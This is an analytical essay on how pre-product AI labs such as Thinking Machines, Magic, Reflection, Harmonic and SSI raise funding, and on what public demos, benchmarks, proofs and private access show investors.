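Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving her job as OpenAI's chief technology officer, is a well-documented case of a neolab that sought a very large round and didn't close it. The lab had raised a $2 billion seed round in July 2025 with nothing to sell. By the time it sought the next round, it had launched Tinker, a tool that lets developers customize open AI models, in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. But the valuation it wanted was far above what a new developer tool could explain.

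In November 2025, Thinking Machines was seeking up to $5 billion more. The valuation under discussion was about $50 billion, though some people put it as high as $60 billion, according to Reuters' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks* (2025), which relayed a Bloomberg story. Investors had valued the company at $12 billion four months earlier.

The lab probably wasn't desperate for cash. Its budget is private, but if its $2 billion was enough for five years at its initial rate of spending, as in the first example, and spending grew 2.5 times a year, the money would last until about June 2027. A lab in that position tries to raise early because the terms look good, and it can survive if investors refuse.

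Five people left Thinking Machines in one week in January 2026, including Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, whom the company had fired. Four of the five joined OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, and Kahn and Goldman (2026) also described key employees returning there in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. Another co-founder had gone to Meta the previous fall, so three of the original six had left. The departures reportedly unsettled investors.

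The round never closed, so the $12 billion from July 2025 remains the last real price, according to the Leonis report carried by 新浪科技. Leonis thinks the $38 billion gap between that price and the one sought in the new round had more to do with investors' mood than with any public change in the research. The departures are consistent with the idea that investors in such labs are mainly buying a team. If they are, losing three co-founders would have changed what they were buying, however the experiments were going. But investors may have hesitated before the January departures, and some staff may have left because their shares no longer looked likely to quadruple in value.

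On March 10, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that Nvidia, which had also joined the seed round, had made "a significant investment" and that the lab would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems, with a planned start in early 2027. Nvidia didn't disclose the amount or explain who would pay for the systems. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. If the construction cost is spread over five years, the two together come to about $8.5 billion a year, before any profit for the owner. At that rate, a full gigawatt would use up $5 billion in about seven months.

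On July 15, Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, which *Inkling* (2026) describes as a large general-purpose model that the lab trained from scratch and that anyone can download and adapt. Seven weeks later, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the lab was trying to raise another $1 billion or more. The Information later raised the figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion, at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, according to Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026). The venture firm Accel would lead the round, and Nvidia would provide about half the money. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, an existing shareholder that had briefed its own investors, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

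In early November, the lab was still in talks to raise $5 billion at the same $40 billion valuation, according to 孙 (2026), in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* ("Former OpenAI CTO launches a new model that users can train themselves"). Around the same time, it released its next model, Inkling 2 Small, which it charges developers to use and train. Investors can now judge the lab by its customers as well as its research, though 孙 reports no revenue figure.

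If the round closes on these terms, the existing owners will have lost very little from the earlier failure. They would give up 11 percent of the company for $5 billion, compared with 9 or 10 percent at the price they wanted in 2025. The critic could point out that the lab released a model and signed up for an enormous amount of computing between the two attempts, which is what refinancing pressure would look like. But the lab was already selling Tinker and working on a consumer product before investors turned it down, so it might have released a model in 2026 anyway.

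The case doesn't show that a failed round is usually harmless. Few labs have a founder as well known as Murati, and fewer have Nvidia as a shareholder. A lab without a backer like Nvidia might have had to accept a much lower valuation or sell the company.

### Selling the lab or its staff

DeepMind is the classic example of a research lab that ended its fundraising by selling itself. Google bought the London company in January 2014, reportedly for between $400 million and $650 million, when DeepMind had no commercial AI product. Co-founder Demis Hassabis has since said that building a business large enough to pay for the research would have taken many years, while Google already had the money and the computers.

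The sale freed DeepMind from having to raise money from outside investors, but it exposed the lab to the commercial pressure on its parent. DeepMind lost money for years, and in 2019 Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. But Alphabet's interests mattered more as AI became valuable. DeepMind's leaders failed to win greater independence in talks that ended in 2021. In 2023 Google, under pressure from ChatGPT, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and gave the combined lab a larger role in its products.

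In 2024 two other AI labs escaped the pressure to raise more money through deals in which a larger company hired their staff but did not buy the lab. Inflection AI had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of about $4 billion. It had a chatbot called Pi but little revenue. In March 2024 Microsoft, one of its investors, hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models, and Inflection used the money to help repay its investors. The payment was about a sixth of Inflection's last valuation.

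Adept, which was developing AI agents for office work, had raised about $415 million. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, along with several colleagues, and licensed its technology. Adept said that its original plan would have required it to devote a lot of attention to raising money for its models. This is an unusually direct case of fundraising changing what a lab did, though a company in trouble has reason to give the most favorable explanation.

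A strong team limits an investor's losses less reliably than Leonis suggests when it cites Inflection, Adept and a third company, Character, as evidence. Investors in startups usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders get anything. If someone bought all of Fernhill for $300 million, the seed investors would take back their $200 million and the founders would share $100 million. If the buyer instead offered the team $300 million in pay, the investors would get nothing. A license fee like Microsoft's is a compromise between the two, but investors can't count on getting one.

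A rival can also hire people one at a time. OpenAI took four people from Thinking Machines in a week, with no reported payment to the lab's shareholders. Each departure makes the remaining team less valuable to a buyer, so the minimum that investors can expect from a sale is likely to drop just when they need it.

The founders are better protected, since a good job at a larger company can serve as the exit payment in Laux's model. But founders who started the lab to do the research they care about most may not be able to continue it. A buyer that wants people who can train frontier models may have no use for Fernhill's slow study of how models work.

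Future employers have to judge founders much as investors do, and visible capability results make founders more attractive to both. An easy exit may therefore leave much of the incentive to produce such results in place. It probably eases the pressure most for people who mainly want to keep doing well-paid research and don't much mind where.

### The 2026 sell-off

A fall in the whole market can make a round fail regardless of what the lab has achieved. When AI-related shares dropped sharply in the fall of 2026, the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to a December report by 24/7 Wall St. Labs without products aren't publicly traded, but many of their backers are, and venture funds need a healthy stock market to sell their stakes in successful companies.

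Some new labs still closed rounds. Dina (2026) reported on November 16, in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*, that Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin had raised $110 million for Noeri, a lab they founded that year. Noeri builds systems for business customers, so it isn't clearly a pre-product lab. Discovery Loop is a closer match. On December 2 it announced a seed round larger than its founders had reportedly sought.

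Neither deal is strong evidence that the sell-off did no harm. Investors may have agreed to the main terms before the worst of it, since rounds can take months. Neither company disclosed a valuation, so outsiders can't tell whether the price fell. Both were also new labs raising money to get started, which is easier than raising a second round after spending the first. Thinking Machines was trying to raise money again during the sell-off. Its price hadn't changed between September and early November, but it hadn't closed the round by then.

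Labs that depend on Nvidia for funding may be the most exposed if a fall in chip stocks makes the company more cautious. Nvidia was expected to supply half of the Thinking Machines round, for example. But weaker demand for AI computing could also make chips cheaper to rent, which could extend the runway of a lab with plenty of cash and short contracts. A lab with little cash and a three-year commitment would still owe the old price while trying to raise money from nervous investors.

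## What labs show in public to win a round

Leonis Capital, the venture firm that counted 119 neolabs, argues that labs and their investors can't agree on what counts as progress because the labs don't go through a shared sequence of outside tests. Without that agreement, a new round is harder to raise. A software company can justify a higher price with its revenue, growth and customer retention, but a lab without a product has only technical milestones. According to the Leonis report carried by 新浪科技, these milestones differ from lab to lab, are mostly private and are rarely comparable.

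The first price therefore depends partly on the founders' careers. After that, Leonis says, the price may move when a leading researcher joins, or when the lab signs a large computing contract, announces a partnership, or shows investors an internal test result it has chosen. A big increase in the last round also helps justify another in the next. Most of these signals concern what goes into the research, so if Fernhill, the hypothetical lab, hired a famous scientist and signed a three-year chip contract, its valuation might rise before anyone had run an experiment.

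The British lab Emulate is an example of how investors first price a lab. Three researchers from Google DeepMind founded it in August 2026 to build world models, AI systems that simulate how the physical world behaves. By mid-September they were in advanced talks to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). The Financial Times put the pre-money valuation at $3.7 billion and Bloomberg at $3 billion, so if Emulate raised the full amount, investors would get between 16 and 19 percent of a company about six weeks old.

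Emulate is unlikely to have had results of its own by then, but its founders had results from earlier work. One of them, Jack Parker-Holder, was a principal researcher on Genie 3, a DeepMind model that turns a text prompt into an interactive 3D environment. Backing a team and backing evidence of capability therefore overlap more than they seem to, since the investors had already seen what these people could do with another company's money and computers.

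Later rounds need something else, and Leonis proposes a different milestone for each kind of lab. If the research is expensive and slow to turn into sales, as at a superintelligence lab, the lab should show a capability that a general-purpose lab couldn't reproduce within one funding cycle. If a breakthrough could sell quickly, the lab should show signed contracts or sales that cover their own costs. The first milestone is almost exactly what the critic expects investors to demand, but Leonis is recommending what investors should ask for, which may differ from what they actually ask for.

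Investors at the venture firm NEA write in *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) that a neolab's backers have to be comfortable holding their shares for five to seven years before any commercial signal arrives, with enough in reserve to fund the company at every stage in between. They also observe that some recent multibillion-dollar rounds went to companies without even a model. NEA has a reason to stress the wait, because it wants founders to see it as patient. But for several years, even a patient investor has to base each funding decision on something other than sales.

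### Demos and tests that a lab designs itself

Magic, a San Francisco company that develops AI for programmers, had 23 employees and no product in August 2024. In *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), it announced a model that could take in 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read, at once. That is about 10 million lines of code or 750 novels. In the same post, Magic announced that it had raised another $320 million from investors including Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the venture firm Sequoia, bringing its total to $515 million.

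Magic tested the model on HashHop, its own benchmark, and had a fair reason for not using the standard one. The standard test hides an odd sentence in a long text, such as a line about two people having coffee in a novel about whales. A model can find the sentence by noticing that it's out of place, without remembering much of the rest. HashHop uses pairs of random strings in shuffled order. Each string leads to another, and the model has to follow a chain of up to six steps. Because the model can't guess or compress random strings, it has to store them all.

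Magic reported perfect scores up to 32 million tokens and scores of 85 to 95 percent at 100 million. It also estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, would need 638 Nvidia H100 chips to hold that much text for one user, while its own model needed a small part of one chip. If those figures are right, Magic had found a way to store and look up a great deal of text with far less hardware. They don't show that the model could do anything useful with a program, because the tested model had been trained on random strings.

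Magic offered two programming demos. In one, a model built a calculator using a set of interface tools that it had seen only in its prompt. In the other, it added a password strength meter to Documenso, an open-source program for signing documents. Magic acknowledged that the model's coding was "not good enough yet", though it "produced the occasional reasonable output", and that the instructions for the meter were more specific than a programmer would normally get.

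A demo shows only that a model works at least occasionally, because it doesn't include the attempts that failed. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts. A viewer who sees only the success can't distinguish this model from one that nearly always works.

Details also change as people repeat them. Data Phoenix's *magic announced a new funding round and a strategic partnership with google* presented the demos as "proof of progress" from a company without a commercially viable product. It credited both demos to the 100-million-token model, though Magic had described the coding model as a separate prototype.

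The investors who put in the $320 million had decided before Magic published the post. They may have seen the same results earlier, but the post itself could only help Magic with later investors or with the engineers it was trying to hire.

More than a year later, a programmer showed that a simple program can pass HashHop. *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* (2026) describes about 300 lines of Python that treat each random string as a single token, which turns the task into looking up a word in a dictionary. The program scored 100 percent at every length up to 10 million tokens, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 100 percent at a thousand tokens to 4 percent at a million. The programmer then made versions of both demos with two small models, one to find the relevant code and one to write the new part. By then, Magic had released no product and published no research paper since its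 announcement.

The result shows that a high HashHop score is weak evidence that a model can work with real code, which was presumably the ability investors were paying for. None of this shows that Magic cheated. The short program has the start and end of each string specified in advance, and it has no other use. Magic had called tests of this kind "toy tasks" that helped its architecture research.

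Magic gave its own account of the missing years in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026). Its first attempts to train larger models in late 2024 "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", and it had to rebuild its methods before it could continue. So the 2024 demos were honest, but they came from a method that didn't yet work for larger models.

In the 2026 post, Magic says it can match the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing, for roughly $500,000. The test measures how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Much of that text is private, including Magic's own code and code it bought from other startups. An outside company, Fireworks, checked the rival models' scores but not Magic's. On a set of 400 private mathematics problems, Magic's best model solved 72 percent after a short period of extra training,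 compared with 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Magic's decision to publish that unfavorable comparison suggests it cared about more than its image.

The timing of the post suggests that Magic may have been running low on money. Magic said in 2024 that it had 8,000 H100 chips. At $2 an hour each, running all of them around the clock would cost about $140 million a year, so the $320 million would have lasted a little over two years. The new post appeared two years and ten days after the old one. But Magic also had earlier funding, may not have paid that rate or used every chip, and was also using the post to recruit staff. It still hadn't released the model, so outsiders couldn't repeat the tests.

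Subquadratic, another company working on very long inputs, has made that easier. When it launched in May 2026, it claimed a 12-million-token window that nobody outside the company had reproduced, and people compared it to Magic. On December 2 it released a model that customers can use. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a 4-million-token window and a score of 92.6 percent at that length on RULER, a test designed by other researchers. Subquadratic ran the test itself, but outsiders can now pay to check the score. A pre-product lab usually can't offer such a check because it has nothing outsiders can use.

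### Benchmark scores

A lab that reports results on a benchmark someone else designed can't mislead investors by tailoring the test to its own model. It can still mislead them by choosing which scores to publish and what to train on.

On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A 100-point lead means people should prefer the higher-rated model about 64 percent of the time.

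*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the study period. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions of their own models in the real Arena and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or barely different.

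A lab can raise its published score by entering identical models and publishing only the best result, because every score includes some luck. Suppose that Fernhill enters the same model many times and that its score varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. Publishing only the best score gains it 11 points on average from two entries, 31 from ten and 37 from twenty. If the versions differ, some of the gain is genuine, because the lab also learns which version people like. Readers can't tell from the published score how much of the gain is luck.

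In the signal model, investors subtract the polishing they expect. To do that here, they would need to know how many versions the lab had tried. If they assume ten, a lab that tried one and reported it honestly looks 31 points worse than it is, so it has a reason to try ten next time.

Selective reporting on the Arena probably did little to help pre-product labs directly, because large companies ran the most private tests, and it may well have hurt the smaller labs. A small lab that enters one model against the best of a large company's ten looks further behind than it is, and its investors can't easily correct for that.

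Labs can also train towards a test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may fit the formats and subjects popular on the Arena too closely, which would make them do better there than on other work. A lab can do this without seeing the questions, by learning what voters like and giving its models more practice at it.

If a benchmark's questions get into the training data, a model may remember the answers. Magic said in 2026 that it had found signs of this in some other companies' models for AIME, an American math contest that labs often use as a benchmark. Magic used private problems instead. This avoids leaked answers, but outsiders have to trust Magic about how hard the problems are and whether it trained on similar ones. An independent organization could keep the questions secret and run the test, but investors would then have to trust that organization and check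 whether the labs fund it.

Reflection AI's first model shows how much a lab can choose what to show, even when it reports its scores openly. Two former DeepMind researchers founded the New York company in March 2024. On October 5, 2026, it unveiled Beam, an open model that anyone can download and run. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in Reflection's own tests, Beam performed about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that Z.ai had released in July and replaced with a newer version in August.

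Reflection put more weight on cost, saying that Beam was three to four times as efficient as other Western companies' open models. Marshall (2026) explained in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Beam still trailed the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a widely used test of tasks on a computer's command line. Reflection was betting that business customers would care more about how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. That is a sensible measure, since tokens cost money, but it is also the one on which Beam did best. A lab whose model scored well but cost more to run could have argued that scores matter more. Reflection released Beam for download on October 16, so outsiders can run both tests themselves.

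Some investors say a small lead wouldn't impress them. Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital expects most neolabs to end up with something slightly better than what already exists. "And if you're incrementally better than alternatives, you don't matter," Garg said in the article that Low reposted. An investor with that view might ignore a gain of a few benchmark points but pay a great deal for a result that looks like a different kind of progress. A surprising demo could then help a founder more than a solid score would, even though the demo is easier to fake.

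Reflection got a high valuation without Beam's scores. In April 2026, more than five months before the company showed its first model, its chief executive, Misha Laskin, told CNBC that it was worth $25 billion. In May it agreed to supply models to the US Department of Energy and the Department of War. It then signed computing deals with SpaceX for $6.3 billion and with the cloud company Nebius for $1 billion.

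Together those deals are worth more than three times the $2 billion that Reflection raised in 2025. A contract of that size shows that a supplier expects the lab to pay, but the supplier may expect this because it thinks investors will fund another round. In that case the contract partly reflects the lab's expected fundraising, and investors who treat it as evidence about the research are relying on each other's willingness to invest.

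### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is harder to embellish than a demo or a score. Harmonic and Axiom Math, two California labs, build AI that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that each step follows from the previous ones. If the software accepts a proof, the argument is correct. An investor who doesn't understand the mathematics can hire someone to run the check.

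Harmonic raised $100 million in July 2025 at a reported valuation of $875 million. Later that month it announced that its system, Aristotle, had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Aristotle produced checked proofs for five of the six problems. In November Harmonic raised another $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion.

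Axiom Math raised its first $64 million in the fall of 2025, at a reported valuation of $300 million, before it had a competition result. That December its system solved all 12 problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for North American undergraduates, though it finished some of the proofs after the students' time had run out. In March 2026 the company reportedly raised $200 million at a valuation of more than $1.6 billion.

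Both labs produced a striking result between two rounds and raised the second at a higher valuation. This fits better than anything at Magic or Reflection with the idea that investors pay for visible progress. It isn't clear how much of the increase the results caused, because valuations of AI companies were rising generally and investors also had other news about the labs.

Lean's check covers only the statement that someone typed in, so if they mistranslated the original problem, the proof may be correct but for a different problem. A lab can also work on a hundred problems and announce only the three it solved, without saying how much computing each proof took or how much its staff helped. Competition problems limit some of this, since everyone gets the same few questions on a known date and can see which ones a lab missed.

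A correct proof may also be weak evidence that a lab is ahead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores on the same Olympiad in the same month, using models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. An investor could be sure that Harmonic's proofs were right and still wonder whether a much larger company would soon do the same as a sideline.

Proofs also suit these labs because their systems learn by reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, and Lean provides one. Joshi and colleagues call such a check the most underestimated asset in this kind of research, because it looks like infrastructure but everything else depends on it to establish what is true. For a mathematics lab, the evidence that impresses investors is therefore close to what its researchers need. Pressure to show progress might hurry them or tempt them to prefer famous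 problems, but it wouldn't change the direction of their work much.

No software can check whether a model is honest the way Lean can check a mathematical proof. If investors come to expect evidence that clear, funding may shift towards questions that software can settle, even if no lab changes its plans.

Mathematics labs also don't have to rely on proofs for long. Leonis groups formal reasoning labs, including mathematics labs, with others whose ideas are cheap to test and quick to sell. It recommends that the 26 neolabs in this group aim for revenue within about 24 months. An investor who follows this advice would wait a little longer for customers if a lab won an Olympiad medal.

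### Rounds and results by date

If investors demand visible progress, valuations should rise mainly after labs show it. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab founded in late 2025, fits that prediction poorly. It had no product on sale, but it raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, four times what it was in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*).

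The founders want to train AI with less data and computing power. To get more out of each chip, they have also been writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips. One of them, Asher Spector, said 10 percent more performance from each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". Spector was describing what success would be worth, and in an account of the round, Stanciuc mentions no published result that shows how close the lab is to achieving it.

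The table compares this round with others. "Public evidence" means what the lab had released since its previous round, or since its founding if it had no previous round. The Thinking Machines rows cover a round that failed and another that was still under discussion in November 2026.

| Date | Lab | Round and valuation | Public evidence | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Magic | $320m at about $1.5bn | Its own test and two demos, in the post that announced the round | None |
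| Apr 2025 | Safe Superintelligence | $2bn at $32bn, up from $5bn | None | None |
| Nov 2025 | Harmonic | $120m at $1.45bn, up from $875m | Olympiad result with checked proofs | None disclosed |
| Nov 2025 | Thinking Machines | Sought up to $5bn at about $50bn, up from $12bn; not closed | Tinker, a tool for developers | Not disclosed |
| Apr 2026 | Reflection AI | $25bn, according to its chief executive | No model | Not disclosed |
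| Oct 2026 | Flapping Airplanes | $1bn at $6bn, up from about $1.5bn | Plans, but no reported result | None |
| Nov 2026 | Thinking Machines | Seeking $5bn at $40bn pre-money | Two models and paying customers | Not disclosed |

Valuations overstate some of these increases. If the $6 billion for Flapping Airplanes includes the $1 billion it had just raised, the company was valued at $5 billion before the new money, up from $1.5 billion, so its share price rose to about 3.3 times its earlier level rather than four. That is still twice the increase at Harmonic, which had far more to show.

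Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose even more, and Ineffable Intelligence's reached $5.1 billion, without either lab publishing anything. Thinking Machines, however, sought a lower valuation after releasing its own models than when it had only a developer tool. Releasing a model may have helped it get back into talks, but it also let investors compare its work directly with other companies' models, with a risk of disappointment that labs avoid by showing nothing.

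These cases count against the simplest version of the critic's view, that investors won't pay more until a lab has shown the public some progress. But they don't show that results have no effect, because the labs in the table are famous and nearly all of them got their money. When investors turn down a lesser-known lab with nothing to show, the lab usually keeps quiet, so no journalist reports a price. Including all the failed rounds would probably make public results look more useful.

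A lab may publish a result shortly before a round by coincidence. If a lab publishes four results a year on average, at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the three months before a given round is about 63 percent. For a lab that averages one result a year, the chance is about 22 percent. A result just before a round is therefore more suspicious at a lab that rarely publishes, such as Magic, than at one that publishes every few months.

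Founders can also time the round to fit the research, rather than the research to fit the round. If Fernhill's team has an unexpected success in month nine, the founders have good reason to call investors while people are talking about it. The result would come just before the round, as the critic predicts, but the need for money wouldn't have affected the research. To tell the two cases apart, one would need evidence, perhaps from old computing budgets or former employees, of whether the team had changed its plans with a round in mind.

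Funding can also produce the results that a lab shows in public. A lab that has just raised $1 billion can afford larger experiments, so it should have more to publish a year later. Reflection had reached a $25 billion valuation and arranged billions of dollars of computing before it announced Beam. The money presumably helped produce the model, although the lab also had good reason to show its investors and government partners a model before asking for more money.

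There are two main explanations for valuations that rose without public results. Investors may have paid for the founders and for the chance that someone else would pay more later, in which case the labs were under little pressure to produce anything visible. Or the founders may have shown investors results in private. In that case, a lab that publishes nothing could be working as hard to impress investors as one that publishes every month, and it might mislead them more easily because outside researchers couldn't test what it showed.

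## What investors are shown in private

A lab that publishes nothing can still show investors its research if it trusts them with it. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have little reason to pay. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure problem.

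Suppose the hypothetical lab Fernhill finds a way to train models at half the usual cost. A large AI company would gain $300 million from the method if it works, but thinks there is only a one in four chance that it does. Without seeing the method, the company should offer at most $75 million. If Fernhill explains it, the company's engineers can confirm that it works and then use it without paying. A patent might not help much, because the company would use the method inside its own data center, where Fernhill couldn't see it.

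Unlike Arrow's buyer, an investor is buying shares in Fernhill rather than the method. A venture fund can't use a training method without a lab, and its shares in Fernhill are worth most if the lab keeps the method secret. But the fund may own part of another lab, or be meeting one next week. Many venture investors refuse to sign confidentiality agreements before a pitch, since they hear similar ideas from many founders and don't want one of them to sue. The disclosure problem is therefore mild when the investor is a fund that backs only one lab, and severe when it is a company that trains its own models.

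### Persuading investors without giving the method away

Founders with a strong reputation can raise money without disclosing anything, though their record doesn't show whether the current idea works. The investor's reputation matters too, because founders will stop confiding in a firm known for leaking secrets.

A lab can also show investors what its system does without revealing how it works. AI suits this better than many inventions because an investor can give the model problems the lab has never seen and check the answers without reading any code. This kind of test is better evidence than a public demo, since the investor chooses the problems and sees the failures.

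It still gives something away, since a rival that learns a thing is possible knows it's worth looking for. Say a rival can think of ten approaches, each of which costs $50 million to try. It believes there is a 20 percent chance that one works, which would be worth $1 billion. Trying them one at a time until one works would cost about $455 million on average, for an expected gain of $200 million, so the rival doesn't try. If it then hears that one of the ten has worked at Fernhill, the expected cost falls to $275 million and the expected gain rises to $1 billion.

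Fernhill could also show investors internal test results, such as a graph of how its model's errors fall as computing power increases, without explaining what is new about the model. But such graphs usually come from small experiments, and their results may not hold at larger scale. Suppose Fernhill's method needs a tenth of the computing power of a standard method in a small experiment. If that advantage halves each time the experiment gets ten times bigger, it will fall from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.25 after a thousandfold increase. An investor who assumed a constant advantage would be badly wrong, even if every point on the graph were accurate.

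Founders also choose which graphs to show. Investors can guard against this by asking for records of every experiment, including abandoned ones, but those records would reveal more of the method than almost anything else in the lab.

Supervised access reveals the most. An investor's technical staff might spend several days at Fernhill, reading the code and choosing experiments for the lab to run. They would leave without copies but would still remember what they saw. Fernhill could instead let in an outside expert who tells the investor only their conclusion, but many of the people who can judge a new way of training AI work for Fernhill's competitors.

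Even a lab that has revealed everything may have some bargaining power left. James Anton and Dennis Yao showed this in *Expropriation and Inventions* (1994), which models an inventor without a patent. Suppose Fernhill's method is worth $300 million to a company that uses it alone, but only $100 million to each of two companies that both have it. If the first company sees the method and refuses to pay, Fernhill could take it to a second, which would cost the first $200 million. The first should therefore pay up to that amount to prevent this. The threat works only if Fernhill has another company to take the method to and would gain by doing so.

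### When the investor is also a supplier or a rival

*Swimming with Sharks* (2008), by Riitta Katila, Jeff Rosenberger and Kathleen Eisenhardt, examines the risk that a corporate investor will take a start-up's technology. It covers corporate investments in start-ups in five American technology industries over 25 years. Start-ups accepted the risk when they needed money or manufacturing that established companies were best placed to provide. They were also more willing to accept it if they had defenses. The defenses that worked were secrecy and timing, such as waiting for a later round before letting a corporate investor in.

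Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver found in *Limitations to Interorganizational Knowledge Acquisition* (2009) that start-ups were less likely to take money from a corporation in their own industry when patents gave weak protection, and more likely to when patents gave strong protection. AI labs are probably closer to the weak-protection case, but they need computing on a scale that few companies can supply, and some of those companies train their own models.

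Alphabet supplies SSI and, as the owner of Google DeepMind, competes with it. Alphabet and Nvidia were shareholders in SSI by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. If SSI showed Alphabet a promising method, it would be revealing that method to a competitor. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

Nvidia also develops models, but it is less of a direct competitor. It does own part of dozens of other labs, and it sells chips to nearly all of them. Other labs could benefit from a secret even if Nvidia's engineers didn't pass it on. If the engineers learned that a new kind of training needed more memory on each chip, Nvidia could add the memory and sell the improved chip to everyone.

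A supplier's decision to invest is also weaker evidence that the research is good than an ordinary fund's. Suppose a chipmaker invests $5 billion in a lab, which spends $4 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips, and the chipmaker keeps 70 cents of each dollar as profit. It gets $2.8 billion back, so it breaks even if its shares end up worth $2.2 billion, while an ordinary fund would need them to be worth $5 billion. The difference disappears when chips are sold out, because the chipmaker could have sold them to somebody else.

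An expert's investment can be weaker evidence that a lab's method is sound if the investor also hopes to sell the lab chips. Suppose that 30 of every 100 labs at this stage have a sound method, and that an expert investor with private access backs 90 percent of the sound labs and 20 percent of the others. A lab it backs then has a 66 percent chance of being sound. If the prospect of chip sales leads the investor to back 60 percent of the unsound labs instead, that chance falls to 39 percent, even though the investor has seen the same research.

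### Nvidia's access to SSI's research

SSI had published no research when it and Nvidia announced a partnership on July 27, 2026. Nvidia entered the partnership "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", according to their joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026). The companies called the investment substantial but gave no amount. They said the money and access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems would let SSI increase its computing by an order of magnitude.

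*Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes a post in which SSI said the tenfold increase in its compute would happen over the next 12 months. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote. Sutskever said much the same in the announcement. Neither the post nor the announcement included a test result, a description of the method or an explanation of what would count as worth scaling.

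The $5 billion figure comes from press reports. Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, attributed it to one person briefed on the deal and described the investment as equity, meaning Nvidia would get shares. Bloomberg had reported the amount earlier. The figure may well be right, but neither company has confirmed it or disclosed the valuation they agreed on.

Without knowing the valuation, outsiders can't tell how impressed Nvidia was. If Nvidia invested $5 billion at the 2025 valuation, it got 13.5 percent of the company, and nothing it saw raised the price. If it got 5 percent, the pre-money valuation was $95 billion, about three times the 2025 valuation.

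Public accounts of the deal also leave out what Nvidia saw, which could have been anything from a few graphs to a working system that its engineers tested. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) credits Nvidia with saying SSI had achieved "a number of significant research milestones". That statement is not in the announcement, where the closest passage is about SSI "quietly advancing a new research direction". Readers of the article could easily think Nvidia had vouched for particular results.

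Two people told Seetharaman that the deal came together within weeks. That would have been enough time to examine existing results and run some small experiments, but probably not to repeat a long training run. It also left SSI little time to build a special demonstration, unless the founders had started preparing before the talks.

Nvidia had been a shareholder for more than a year, yet the companies presented its access to the research as exceptional. Owning shares in SSI apparently doesn't entitle an investor to see much of that research. SSI's behavior fits the pattern Katila and colleagues found. It raised its first money in 2024, took on Nvidia and Alphabet as shareholders in 2025, and opened its research to a corporate investor only when it wanted a much larger computer.

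Nvidia may also have been buying some of the knowledge it was shown. According to the announcement on Nvidia's website, the two companies agreed to work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, "leveraging SSI's unique insights into the future of AI". In Arrow's problem, the seller gives away whatever it reveals before the buyer pays. Here, SSI agreed to share some further knowledge in return for money and chips. The public terms don't indicate whether Nvidia may use that knowledge in products it sells to SSI's rivals.

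The new money may not last long at the larger scale. SSI doesn't publish its spending, but suppose its computing was costing $300 million a year. Ten times as much computing at the same prices would cost $3 billion a year and use up $5 billion in 20 months. SSI would need to persuade investors again, and by then it should have results from the larger computer to show them.

### The model expected in August

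In early August, Gavin Baker made a podcast remark that raised hopes of a first SSI model that month. Baker founded Atreides Management, one of SSI's investors, which gave him a possible source of information. He also had a reason to create excitement, since a higher price in SSI's next round would make the fund's shares more valuable.

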